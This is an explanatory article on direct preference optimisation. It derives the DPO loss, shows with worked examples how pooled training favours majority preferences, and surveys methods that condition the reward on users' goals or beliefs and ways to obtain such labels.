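# Conditioning the reward in preference optimisation on users' goals and beliefs

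## What preference optimisation learns when users disagree

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons between responses. A person picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and training makes responses like that one more probable and responses like the other less probable. The common methods fit a single reward, a numerical score for how good a response is, to everyone's choices. This does little harm when people want roughly the same thing, but on many prompts they do not. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether the availability of overseas products is good for one's country, a question on which members of the same family may differ. Several newer methods therefore let the reward depend on more than the prompt and the response, such as a goal the user has stated, a belief the user holds, or an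 intent that a classifier infers. The case for these methods rests on what the common methods learn from people who disagree, which we can work out almost exactly.

### From choices to a reward

The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Getting from choices to a reward takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

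$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5 and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9; to go the other way, from a probability to a gap, one takes the logarithm of the odds, or logit. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and the derivation below depends on this. The model also leaves room for inconsistency, since someone who prefers $y_1$ with probability 0.9 will still pick $y_2$ one time in ten.

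Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses this model in two steps. It first fits a separate reward model to the preference pairs. It then adjusts the language model $\pi$ so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was fitted, and because without the penalty the language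 model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a small $\beta$ lets the model move far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rests on the fact that this objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt. The KL divergence is itself an average, namely of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own responses, so the whole objective is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

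$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution: it takes the reference model's probabilities and weights each up or down according to the reward. Its values just fail to sum to one. Their sum is the partition function, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and dividing by it gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not involve $\pi$, training cannot alter it, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best model is therefore

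$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every response the model could possibly write, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that nobody can enumerate those. Rafailov and colleagues got round the difficulty by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

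$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The intractable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both and subtracts out. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, what is left is the reward margin

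$$M_\theta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)},$$

and the probability of the observed choice is $\sigma(M_\theta)$. DPO makes the observed choices as probable as it can, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\,[\,\log \sigma(M_\theta)\,].$$

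The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, defined up to a term that does not depend on the response. It is computed from the language model's own probabilities, without a separate reward network. Rafailov and colleagues prove that substituting it for the reward loses no generality, because as long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each reward the Bradley-Terry model can express has exactly one equivalent of this form.

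Training on a pair raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-M_\theta)$. This weight is near one for pairs the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin and near zero for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

DPO's appeal was practical. By Xiao and colleagues' count, it keeps two models in memory, while classic RLHF needs four. Rafailov and colleagues, who tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, also used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for those from the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

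### A population split seventy to thirty

The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the response, but not on the person who made the choice. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call this the preference homogeneity assumption. A small invented example shows the problem it causes.

Suppose that response A to the question about overseas products welcomes them and response B warns against them. Of the users, 70% prefer A with probability 0.9, and the other 30% prefer A with probability 0.1. Pooled DPO, which trains on everyone's pairs together, receives A as the chosen response in a share of

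$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

of the pairs, and B in the remaining 0.34. Write $M$ for the margin in favour of A. A pair in which somebody chose B has the margin $-M$, so the average loss is

$$-0.66 \log \sigma(M) - 0.34 \log \sigma(-M).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(M) - 0.66$, which is zero at $M = \log(0.66/0.34) \approx 0.66$. (The probability and its logit round to the same figure by coincidence.) Yao and colleagues describe conflicting pairs as terms that can cancel each other out, which is a little loose. The two margins are exact opposites, but the losses do not sum to zero. They push $M$ in opposite directions until they balance at a value that favours the majority's preference.

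The trained model strongly favours A, even though the margin of 0.66 is small compared with the groups' own margins of 2.2 and −2.2. The margin equals $\beta$ times a difference of log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and a reference model indifferent between A and B, the log-odds of A over B are $0.66/0.1 \approx 6.6$, or odds of about 760 to 1. The model therefore gives A about 99.9% of the time, even to users in the minority, who would choose B nine times in ten.

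The reference model offers little protection because its odds only multiply the result. If it favoured B by ten to one, the trained model would still choose A in almost 99% of cases. A larger $\beta$ makes the outcome less extreme. With a reference model that favours neither, A's share falls to 79% at 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, and to 66% at 1, the same as in the data.

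The model now reproduces the population's choices in aggregate, but this does not solve the problem, because it gives A two times in three to every user, including those who want it one time in ten. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) constructs a starker case. Two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model assigns 0.2 to the first group and 0.8 to the second. The model matches the overall distribution exactly while being badly wrong about both groups.

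Choices also carry little information about how much is at stake for the chooser. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly favour a response that the other 10% find deeply offensive. The first group gives this response a reward of 1 and the second gives it −10, while everyone gives the alternative 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 56% of choices then go to the offensive response. Once a person is practically certain to reject a response, finding it even more offensive cannot change the data. By the same arithmetic as above, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and an indifferent reference model would produce the offensive response about 92% of the time.

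A single reward can match the pooled choice rate between two responses, but it may not match all the pooled rates among three. Suppose we add a response C, and the majority ranks the three A, B, C with reward gaps of 2.2 between neighbours, while the minority holds the reverse order with the same gaps. The population prefers A to B at a rate of 0.66 and B to C at the same rate. Any single Bradley-Terry reward that matches those two rates must put A over C at 0.79, but the true rate is 0.70. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of Bradley-Terry users need not follow a Bradley-Terry model. When it doesn't, DPO can only approximate the pooled rates, and the approximation it learns depends on how often the dataset compares each response with the others. In one of their constructions, raising a third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking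 of the other two, however much data there is.

These calculations describe what training would converge to with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Real training runs stop short of that, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Margins during training

Yao and colleagues looked for the effect in training runs, as groundwork for their own method, group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO). They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B with plain DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. They then sorted the test pairs by the belief behind the chosen response, meaning how much a person agrees with a stance on the question. Majority pairs were those whose chosen response expressed the most common belief, minority pairs were those whose chosen response expressed the rarest, and the rest formed a separate set. In both models, the reward margins of the majority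 pairs grew over training, while those of the minority pairs stayed negative and kept falling.

If one user chose A over B and another chose B over A, the second margin is the first with its sign reversed, so further optimisation cannot raise both. The pairs in this work were not all mirror images like these, because Yao and colleagues drew each rejected response at random from those expressing a different belief. The curves therefore show something the algebra does not, which is that rare views also lost ground when the responses they competed with varied.

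Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The algebra does not depend on model size, so pooled DPO has the same optimum on a larger model if the prompts and choices are the same. These runs do not show how close a current model would come to that optimum, or whether a more capable model would pick up hints in the prompt about who is asking. If the wording of a question reveals the user's views, the two groups are in effect sending different prompts, and even pooled DPO can learn to answer them differently.

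### Disagreement and labelling noise

The 34% of pairs that favour B could be mistakes or real minority preferences. People who misread, click the wrong button or lose interest would withdraw the label on reflection, whereas a minority user who prefers B would stand by it. Yao and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO treat minority preferences as mistakes because they assume that preferences are universal.

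Noise and real disagreement call for different remedies. Some variants of DPO aim to reduce the effect of noise by limiting the influence of pairs that contradict the rest, but when users really disagree, the same correction could discount the minority further. The choice between DPO and RLHF also depends on why labels conflict. Xiao and colleagues describe DPO as highly sensitive to noisy labels, whereas a separate reward model can smooth them out. That is an advantage when the labels are errors, but when they reflect real disagreement, a separate reward model is still one reward for everybody, and Shirali and colleagues note that their analysis of DPO carries over to RLHF.

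Pooled data cannot show which condition holds. A second population in which every user prefers A with probability 0.66 would produce pairs with the same statistics as the split population, and DPO would arrive at the same model. Giving A 99.9% of the time is defensible in the second population, since everyone mildly prefers it. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator in a broad class, which covers most practical learning methods, can consistently recover from anonymous pairs how much preferences vary between users. Two labels per user are enough to distinguish the two populations, because two independent choices by one user agree 82% of the time in the split population and 55% in the uniform one. People don't answer the same question twice independently, but the method of Shirali and colleagues allows the two labels to come from different prompts and uses a fitted model to fill in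 the rest.

According to Wu and Bodhwani, pluralistic alignment, the research area this work belongs to, treats disagreement as part of what a model should capture. A model need not capture every disagreement, though. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single model for everyone may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than catering to individuals. They also point out that a developer may be unable to tell users apart once the model is in use.

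Adding a goal variable $z$ as an input to the reward is meant to let it score a response to a prompt for a user with a particular goal or belief. The two groups' choices would then no longer conflict, because the same response could have a different score for each group. The model could give A to the 70% and B to the 30%, provided that $z$ separates the two groups and the model has $z$ when a user asks.

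## Writing a goal or belief into the reward

Adding a goal variable $z$ to DPO takes little new mathematics. The derivation only requires that each preference pair come with a value of $z$. The reward becomes $r(x,z,y)$, and the language model, which receives $z$ along with the prompt $x$, becomes $\pi(y \mid x,z)$.

### The conditioned implicit reward

Fix a prompt and a goal. The steps that gave the unconditioned reward apply unchanged, with the pair $(x,z)$ in the place of the prompt, and lead to

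$$r(x,z,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x,z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,z)} + \beta \log Z(x,z), \qquad Z(x,z) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,z)\, e^{r(x,z,y)/\beta}.$$

The partition function now depends on the goal as well as the prompt, but still not on the response. A user with goal $z$ prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,z,y_c) - r(x,z,y_r))$, so $\beta \log Z(x,z)$ subtracts out as before. This leaves the conditioned margin and its loss:

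$$M_\theta(z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x,z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x,z)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x,z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x,z)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z,y_c,y_r)}\,[\,\log \sigma(M_\theta(z))\,].$$

Yao and colleagues use this loss in GDPO, with a belief as $z$. *A-IPO* (adaptive intent-driven preference optimisation; Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same reward, but uses as $z$ an intent that a classifier infers from the prompt. A reward can also be conditioned on $z$ without DPO. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) conditions a separate reward model on $z$ and then trains a policy by reinforcement learning.

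Both responses in a pair must have the same $z$, or the cancellation fails. This condition is easy to violate when each response in the data expresses its own belief. If the chosen response had the goal $z_1$ and the rejected one $z_2$, the margin would contain the term $\beta \log Z(x,z_1) - \beta \log Z(x,z_2)$, which is intractable. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the probabilities of both responses under the chosen response's belief, even though the rejected response expresses a different one. A similar problem arises in *CHiP* (2025), a preference method for models that handle both images and text. When it compares responses token by token, the chosen and rejected texts have different preceding words, so their partition functions do not cancel.

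For each value of $z$ this is an ordinary DPO problem, and one network has to solve all of them. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one network can do this, using the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The condition specified which of two images was better on each of several qualities, such as beauty and fit to the prompt. The single conditioned model ranked pairs about as accurately as specialist models trained on one quality each. This suggests that a network can learn several rewards at once, but image qualities are very different from the goals of a language model's many users.

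### Comparing rewards across goals

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the free offset in the reward affects neither people's choices nor the best model. This offset can now differ for each goal. Adding 5 to the reward of every response under one goal and subtracting 3 under another has no observable effect. So if a response has a reward of 4 under the first goal and 1 under the second, that is not evidence that it serves a user with the first goal better.

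Using the log-ratio without the partition function does not solve this, because it only sets the offset by a convention that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses equals one for every goal. So we can't compare a response's implicit rewards across goals to find which goal it serves best, or use these rewards to pick the response that is best for the worst-off user. Averaging the rewards over goals does give a ranking that doesn't depend on the offsets, since they add the same constant to every response, but the ranking still depends on the rewards' scale.

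A separate difficulty is that choices alone don't determine the scale of the reward. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model follows if the difference between two scores contains logistic noise. If the noise has scale $s$ and the true gap is $\Delta$, the choice probability is $\sigma(\Delta/s)$, so we can infer the ratio $\Delta/s$ from choices, but not $\Delta$ or $s$ separately. For example, two groups might want the same thing equally strongly, but one chooses carefully and the other hurriedly. If the careful group chooses its favoured response 99% of the time and the hurried group 75%, their margins $\Delta/s$ are 4.6 and 1.1.

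Poddar and colleagues warn that reward scales can therefore vary widely between users and interfere with later reinforcement learning, so they bound the rewards with a scheme based on pairwise classification. DPO has no later reinforcement-learning stage, but the scale still matters because training shifts the log-odds between two responses by $M/\beta$. In the example, the model would move about four times as far from the reference model for the careful group as for the hurried one.

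### Whether the reference model receives the goal

In GDPO and A-IPO, the reference model receives $z$. Jang and colleagues omit it and divide by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The algebra still works because $Z$ depends only on $x$ and $z$ and so cancels. But the penalty then keeps the policy close to how the reference model behaves without $z$, rather than how it behaves given $z$.

Suppose that a reference model favours A by ten to one when its input includes the goal, and is indifferent otherwise. The user's own margin is 2.2, or odds of nine to one. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that receives the goal, the trained model has odds of $10 \times 9$, or 90 to 1, and gives A 98.9% of the time. If the reference model does not receive the goal, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as the user's own. At $\beta = 0.1$ the difference hardly matters, because the model almost always gives A in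 both cases.

Averaging over users shows more exactly what the second version penalises. Write $\bar{\pi}$ for the model's distribution over responses when we average out the goal. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + I(y;z \mid x).$$

The last term is the mutual information between response and goal, which measures how much a response reveals about the goal that prompted it. The objective multiplies this term by $\beta$ and so penalises any dependence of the model's responses on the goal. A reference model that receives $z$ removes the penalty for any dependence on the goal that it already has.

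That is an advantage only if the reference model can use $z$. Yao and colleagues start from a model already trained by supervised fine-tuning to write belief tokens. If the tokens were unfamiliar, the reference model's probabilities would be more or less arbitrary, and they would enter every margin. Jang and colleagues feed the condition through modules added to the original image model, so the unconditioned original is a natural reference. A current language model usually responds to a written goal before any preference training, so the two versions probably differ more for such a model than for GPT-2 Large. This is an inference from how the loss works, and the experiments with GDPO and A-IPO did not test it.

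### The seventy-thirty split with types known

In the running example of a population split seventy to thirty between A and B, let $z$ be the user's true type. The average loss separates into two parts, each with a margin of its own:

$$0.7\,[-0.9 \log \sigma(M_1) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-M_1)] \;+\; 0.3\,[-0.1 \log \sigma(M_2) - 0.9 \log \sigma(-M_2)].$$

The minimum lies at $M_1 = \log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ and $M_2 \approx -2.20$, which are the groups' own margins. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an indifferent reference model, the model's log-odds are ten times as large, or odds of about 3.5 billion to one in favour of the response the user's group prefers. The model still exaggerates each user's preference, since the user would pick the other response one time in ten, but it no longer gives the minority what the majority wants.

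The table gives the lowest average loss that pooled and conditioned training can reach, in nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). For comparison, assigning every choice a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.693.

| Users | Pooled DPO | Conditioned on type |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (70%) | 0.482 | 0.325 |
| Minority (30%) | 1.012 | 0.325 |
| All | 0.641 | 0.325 |

The pooled model does worse than a coin toss on the minority's pairs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that the pooled choice rate is always further from the minority's rate than from the majority's. In this example, the distances are 0.56 and 0.24. Conditioning therefore helps the minority most, and this 30% accounts for about two thirds of the total reduction in loss.

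A model that matches the true choice probabilities has a loss equal to the entropy of the choice, which is the uncertainty that remains given the model's inputs. That entropy is 0.641 nats given the prompt alone and 0.325 nats given the prompt and the user's type $z$. The reduction in loss of 0.316 nats, just under half a bit, is therefore the information that $z$ carries about the choice once the prompt is known. The remaining 0.325 nats come from users' own inconsistency, which knowing their type cannot remove.

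If every user preferred A with probability 0.66, knowing a user's type would not help predict their preference. Both margins would be 0.66, and the loss would stay at 0.641. In the case with a third response C, conditioning also removes the pooled reward's unavoidable misfit, because each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model. Mixing their predictions in the right proportions gives the true rate of 0.70 for A over C.

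### The guarantee for added variables and its limits

Wang and colleagues prove that adding the intent, which helped in the example, can never make the best attainable result worse. They first show in a lemma that the lowest expected loss attainable with the prompt and the intent is never higher than the lowest attainable with the prompt alone, whatever the loss function. They then apply this to preference data in a theorem, which states that the best expected log-likelihood among rewards that may depend on the intent is at least as high as among rewards that may not. This is because the rewards that may depend on the intent include all those that ignore it, and searching a larger class cannot make the best result worse.

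The proof does not require $z$ to be relevant. If $z$ were the last digit of the user's telephone number, the result would still hold, but with equality. A strict improvement requires $z$ to carry information about the user's choice that the prompt does not. This is a problem for A-IPO, which computes the intent from the prompt with the help of passages retrieved from Wikipedia. An intent computed this way adds no such information, so the theorem allows for no gain. If A-IPO does better than DPO, the reason must be that a model of limited size, trained on limited data, learns the pattern more easily when the intent is stated explicitly.

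The lemma and theorem describe the best possible reward for a known distribution, but real training has only a sample. With 1,000 comparisons of A and B, the pooled margin has a standard error of about 0.07. The minority's margin is estimated from only 300 of those comparisons and has a standard error of about 0.19. With many goals and few pairs for each, a conditioned reward can easily predict new choices worse than a pooled one, unless the model applies what it learns from one goal to others.

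The larger class also contains the reward that ignores $z$, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a better one. If a model can rank most training pairs correctly from the prompt and responses alone, it gains little in training from using the goal. The theorem also does not cover a wrong $z$. It compares rewards under a single fixed distribution, so it does not apply to a model that is trained on goals users stated themselves and then given guessed goals in use.

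A conditioned model can handle a change in the mix of users better than a pooled model, but a change in users' preferences can hurt it more. If the shares of the two groups swap to 30% and 70%, the pooled model's loss rises from 0.641 to 0.853, while the conditioned model's loss stays at 0.325, provided each group keeps choosing as before. If both groups became indifferent between A and B, the conditioned model's loss would rise to 1.204, compared with 0.747 for the pooled model, because its larger margins would predict strong preferences that neither group still had.

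### Text, tokens and learned vectors

The formulas don't specify how $z$ reaches the network. The simplest way is to write it into the prompt. Conditioned DPO is then ordinary DPO on a longer prompt, so existing training code runs unchanged. A model that can interpret the words can in principle act on goals that never occurred in training and treat similar goals similarly. For this reason, Li and colleagues feed the user's description through the language model's own input embeddings, which puts it in a form the model already uses. Text also lets users read and correct the information the model has about them. But users have to put their preferences into words, and Li and colleagues consider it impractical to expect them to do so fully.

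A special token suits a goal variable with a short, fixed list of values, though such a list cannot express a goal that its designers left out. For survey questions, Yao and colleagues use six tokens for different degrees of agreement, each followed by a brief description such as "Very bad". To match a group's distribution of beliefs, GDPO needs the model's probability for each belief, which it can read at the token's single position. The description supplies the meaning that a new token lacks, but the two can disagree. On data from the United States, they matched in 86.0% of cases for GPT-2 Large and 98.9% for Pythia-2.8B, both trained with GDPO.

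Learned vectors can capture preferences that users never put into words. Li and colleagues give each known user an embedding with a shared part and an individual offset, which the model receives like a few extra input tokens. New users get only the shared part. The embedding can be used alongside a written description. On three tasks, one of which used conversations with 1,500 real users, this approach did better than personalising by prompts. That result doesn't show which encoding is better, because the approach also adds preference training on individual users' choices.

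The argument for vectors is strongest when many users have supplied only a few choices each. According to *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), earlier work gives strong evidence that shared factors and user-specific coefficients can often represent users' different rewards. In its simplest form this means

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where everyone's data help to fit the factors $\phi_k$, and a new user's choices only have to determine the $K$ weights. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) has a similar economy, with a linear map from each user's vector to adjustments in the scores of the available options.

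A few choices give only a rough estimate of such a vector, and the loss can account for this uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) treats the reward gap as a normal distribution and averages $\sigma$ over it. The average has no closed form, so the method uses David MacKay's approximation, which divides the mean gap by $\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation. A gap known to be exactly 2.2 implies a choice probability of 0.90, but if 2.2 is the mean and the standard deviation is 2, the probability falls to about 0.80. Users cannot read a learned vector, so they cannot tell when it is wrong.

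New tokens and vectors also start without any learned effect on the responses. Jang and colleagues set the weights of their new modules to zero to preserve what the image model had already learned, so the modules had no effect at first. Before preference training, they therefore froze the rest of the network and used supervised training to teach the modules to reconstruct preferred images from the condition. Text in the prompt needs no such preparation if the model can already follow it. This advantage should be larger for current models than for GPT-2 Large or Pythia-2.8B, although neither GDPO nor A-IPO was run on a model that could confirm it.

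### A condition alone, or an added reward term

In GDPO, the belief affects the reward only as a condition on the two models' probabilities. A-IPO adds an explicit term and uses

$$r'(x,z,y) = r(x,z,y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y,z),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar a response is to the inferred intent and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. Wang and colleagues argue that GDPO lacks a comparable way to adjust how strongly the belief affects the margin. An explicit term gives the developer that control and states directly what counts as serving the goal. In their tests with GPT-2 Large on a benchmark of culturally specific prompts that they built themselves, the win rate was 62.1% with the condition alone and 68.1% with the similarity term as well.

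The similarity term does not, however, let the reward represent anything new. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem, applied with $(x,z)$ as the prompt, shows that a conditioned implicit reward can already represent any dependence on the goal, including similarity to it. Wang and colleagues note that choices determine only the sum of the log-ratio and similarity parts, so the data cannot determine the similarity term's weight. The term also adds a measure that may be wrong, since a response can resemble a description of the goal without doing much to serve it. Conditioning alone avoids that risk, but the model must then learn what the goal means entirely from the preference pairs.

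## Obtaining goals and beliefs from data

The conditioned loss needs a value of $z$ for every preference pair, but most preference datasets record only which response won. A developer can ask people about their goals or use a language model to infer them from existing data. Asking is slow and expensive, but people can state their goals before making any choice. The cheaper methods often infer the goal from the choice itself, and the resulting labels fit the training data much better than they predict anyone's next choice.

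### Goals in users' own words

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 crowdworkers from 75 countries described what they wanted before any of them talked to a language model. Each participant wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave and a short description of their own values and guiding principles, then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Most then held six conversations. In each, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer. PRISM links every score to the participant's profile, so it contains both stated goals and actual choices for the same people.

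Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average to complete both the survey and the conversations. That comes to about £10.50 each, or just under £16,000 in total.

Such statements are typically too general to tell users apart. Average importance ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness lay between 86 and 89 out of 100. If nearly everyone wants factual answers, a goal variable that records this is almost constant and cannot explain why choices differ. Opinions varied much more on whether a model should reflect the user's own values, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The written descriptions also shared themes such as honesty, hard work and empathy, and knowing that a person values honesty does little to predict which of two summaries they would pick.

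One remedy is to look at relative priorities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM and measured each importance rating against the participant's own average. This left no profile for the 33 of 1,396 participants who had rated all seven qualities in the analysis the same.

### Survey answers

Everyone who takes a survey answers the same questions, so $z$ has a fixed set of values. GDPO takes beliefs from survey answers in one of its two experiments. Public opinion surveys are also cheap for a developer because others have already paid to run them.

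The main limitation of published survey results is that they often come as totals, without individual profiles. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) presents a method that needs only the totals. It generates a pool of language-model agents with varied profiles, has each agent answer the survey, and chooses a weighted subset whose combined answers match the published proportions. In tests on 14 rounds of the American Trends Panel, a US opinion survey, the method cost about $0.80 per survey.

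The method reproduces a population's answers without identifying who holds which view, and more than one set of agents can produce the same totals. A developer can learn from the totals how common each goal is, but not the $z$ for a particular preference pair. To find $z$, the developer has to collect both answers and choices from the same people, as in PRISM, or construct the pairs from the answers, as Yao and colleagues did for GDPO.

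### Beliefs mined from preference pairs

When nobody has asked the annotators anything, a language model can guess what lay behind their choices. Yao and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They drew 300 examples at random and had GPT-4o write the conflicting statements that might underlie the choice in each. GPT-4 then merged similar statements, which left 23 that applied to more than one example, and sorted these into seven groups:

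- accurate and helpful information
- ethics and responsibility
- health and safety
- cultural sensitivity and respect
- practical advice and daily life
- educational and informational clarity
- empathy and understanding

In the last step, each response in a pair receives a label for whether preferring it implies agreement or disagreement with the relevant statement.

In one preference pair, the question is how to rob a casino. The chosen response advises against it because the odds are bad, and the rejected response suggests writing a Python script. The statement for this pair is "Do not promote illegal, harmful, or unethical activities." Preferring the first response counts as agreeing with the statement, and preferring the second counts as disagreeing. For conditioned DPO, $x$ is the question, $z$ is agreement with the statement, $y_c$ is the advice against robbery and $y_r$ is the Python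 suggestion. An annotator with the opposite preference would supply the same two responses in reverse order, with $z$ set to disagreement, so the two pairs would no longer conflict.

The two choices would stop conflicting whatever the reason for the second, and this is how the method typically goes wrong. An annotator who clicked the wrong button would also get the label "disagree", so mining turns labelling noise into apparent differences of belief. The statement may also miss the real reason for a choice. A Python script would not help anyone rob a casino, so annotators may have rejected that response because it made no sense.

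In another published pair, a user asks where to find clean needles for injecting drugs. The chosen response claims not to understand, and the rejected one offers to pass the user on to someone who can help. Yao and colleagues label the chosen response as agreeing with the statement about harmful activities and the rejected one as neutral. But someone who cares about users' health might well prefer the rejected response, since clean needles prevent infections and promoting safe practices is part of another of the 23 statements. Some of the statements are also hard to disagree with. Few people would oppose accuracy and clarity, so a "disagree" label there probably reflects a mistake or an unrelated reason.

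Yao and colleagues offer the trial as an illustration and did not train a model on the mined beliefs. Both of their experiments used data in which the beliefs were already known. They suggest that a developer could count the labels to estimate how common each belief is, then choose the proportions for safety topics so that the model keeps to safe answers.

### Value labels for existing datasets

A developer can also start from a fixed list of values and look for preference pairs relevant to each one. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. They used the language model Qwen-3.6-27B to label six public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. For every pair and value, the model answered A or B to indicate which response followed the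 value better, or NA if neither was clearly better or the value was irrelevant.

A pair is labelled as relevant to a value if the probabilities the model gives to A and B differ by at least 0.5. For example, a pair with probabilities of 0.70 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.15 for NA would count, because the difference is 0.55. If A fell to 0.55 and NA rose to 0.30, the difference would be 0.40 and the pair would not count.

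Liu and colleagues judged 334,610 pairs in this way, or about 22 million combinations of pair and value. About 82% of the pairs were relevant to at least one value. An optimisation routine then assigned each pair to at most one value, giving priority to values for which the difference was large. This produced 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, or 196,000 pairs in total. They dropped the other 17 values for lack of data. The procedure needs no new annotators, so almost all of the expense is computing time.

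They trained a separate DPO model on each set, starting from four base models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The training consistently moved a model towards its target value. The labels are therefore useful for training models much newer than those in the GDPO and A-IPO experiments. None of these models received a value as input, so the experiment does not show whether one model could switch between the 49 values.

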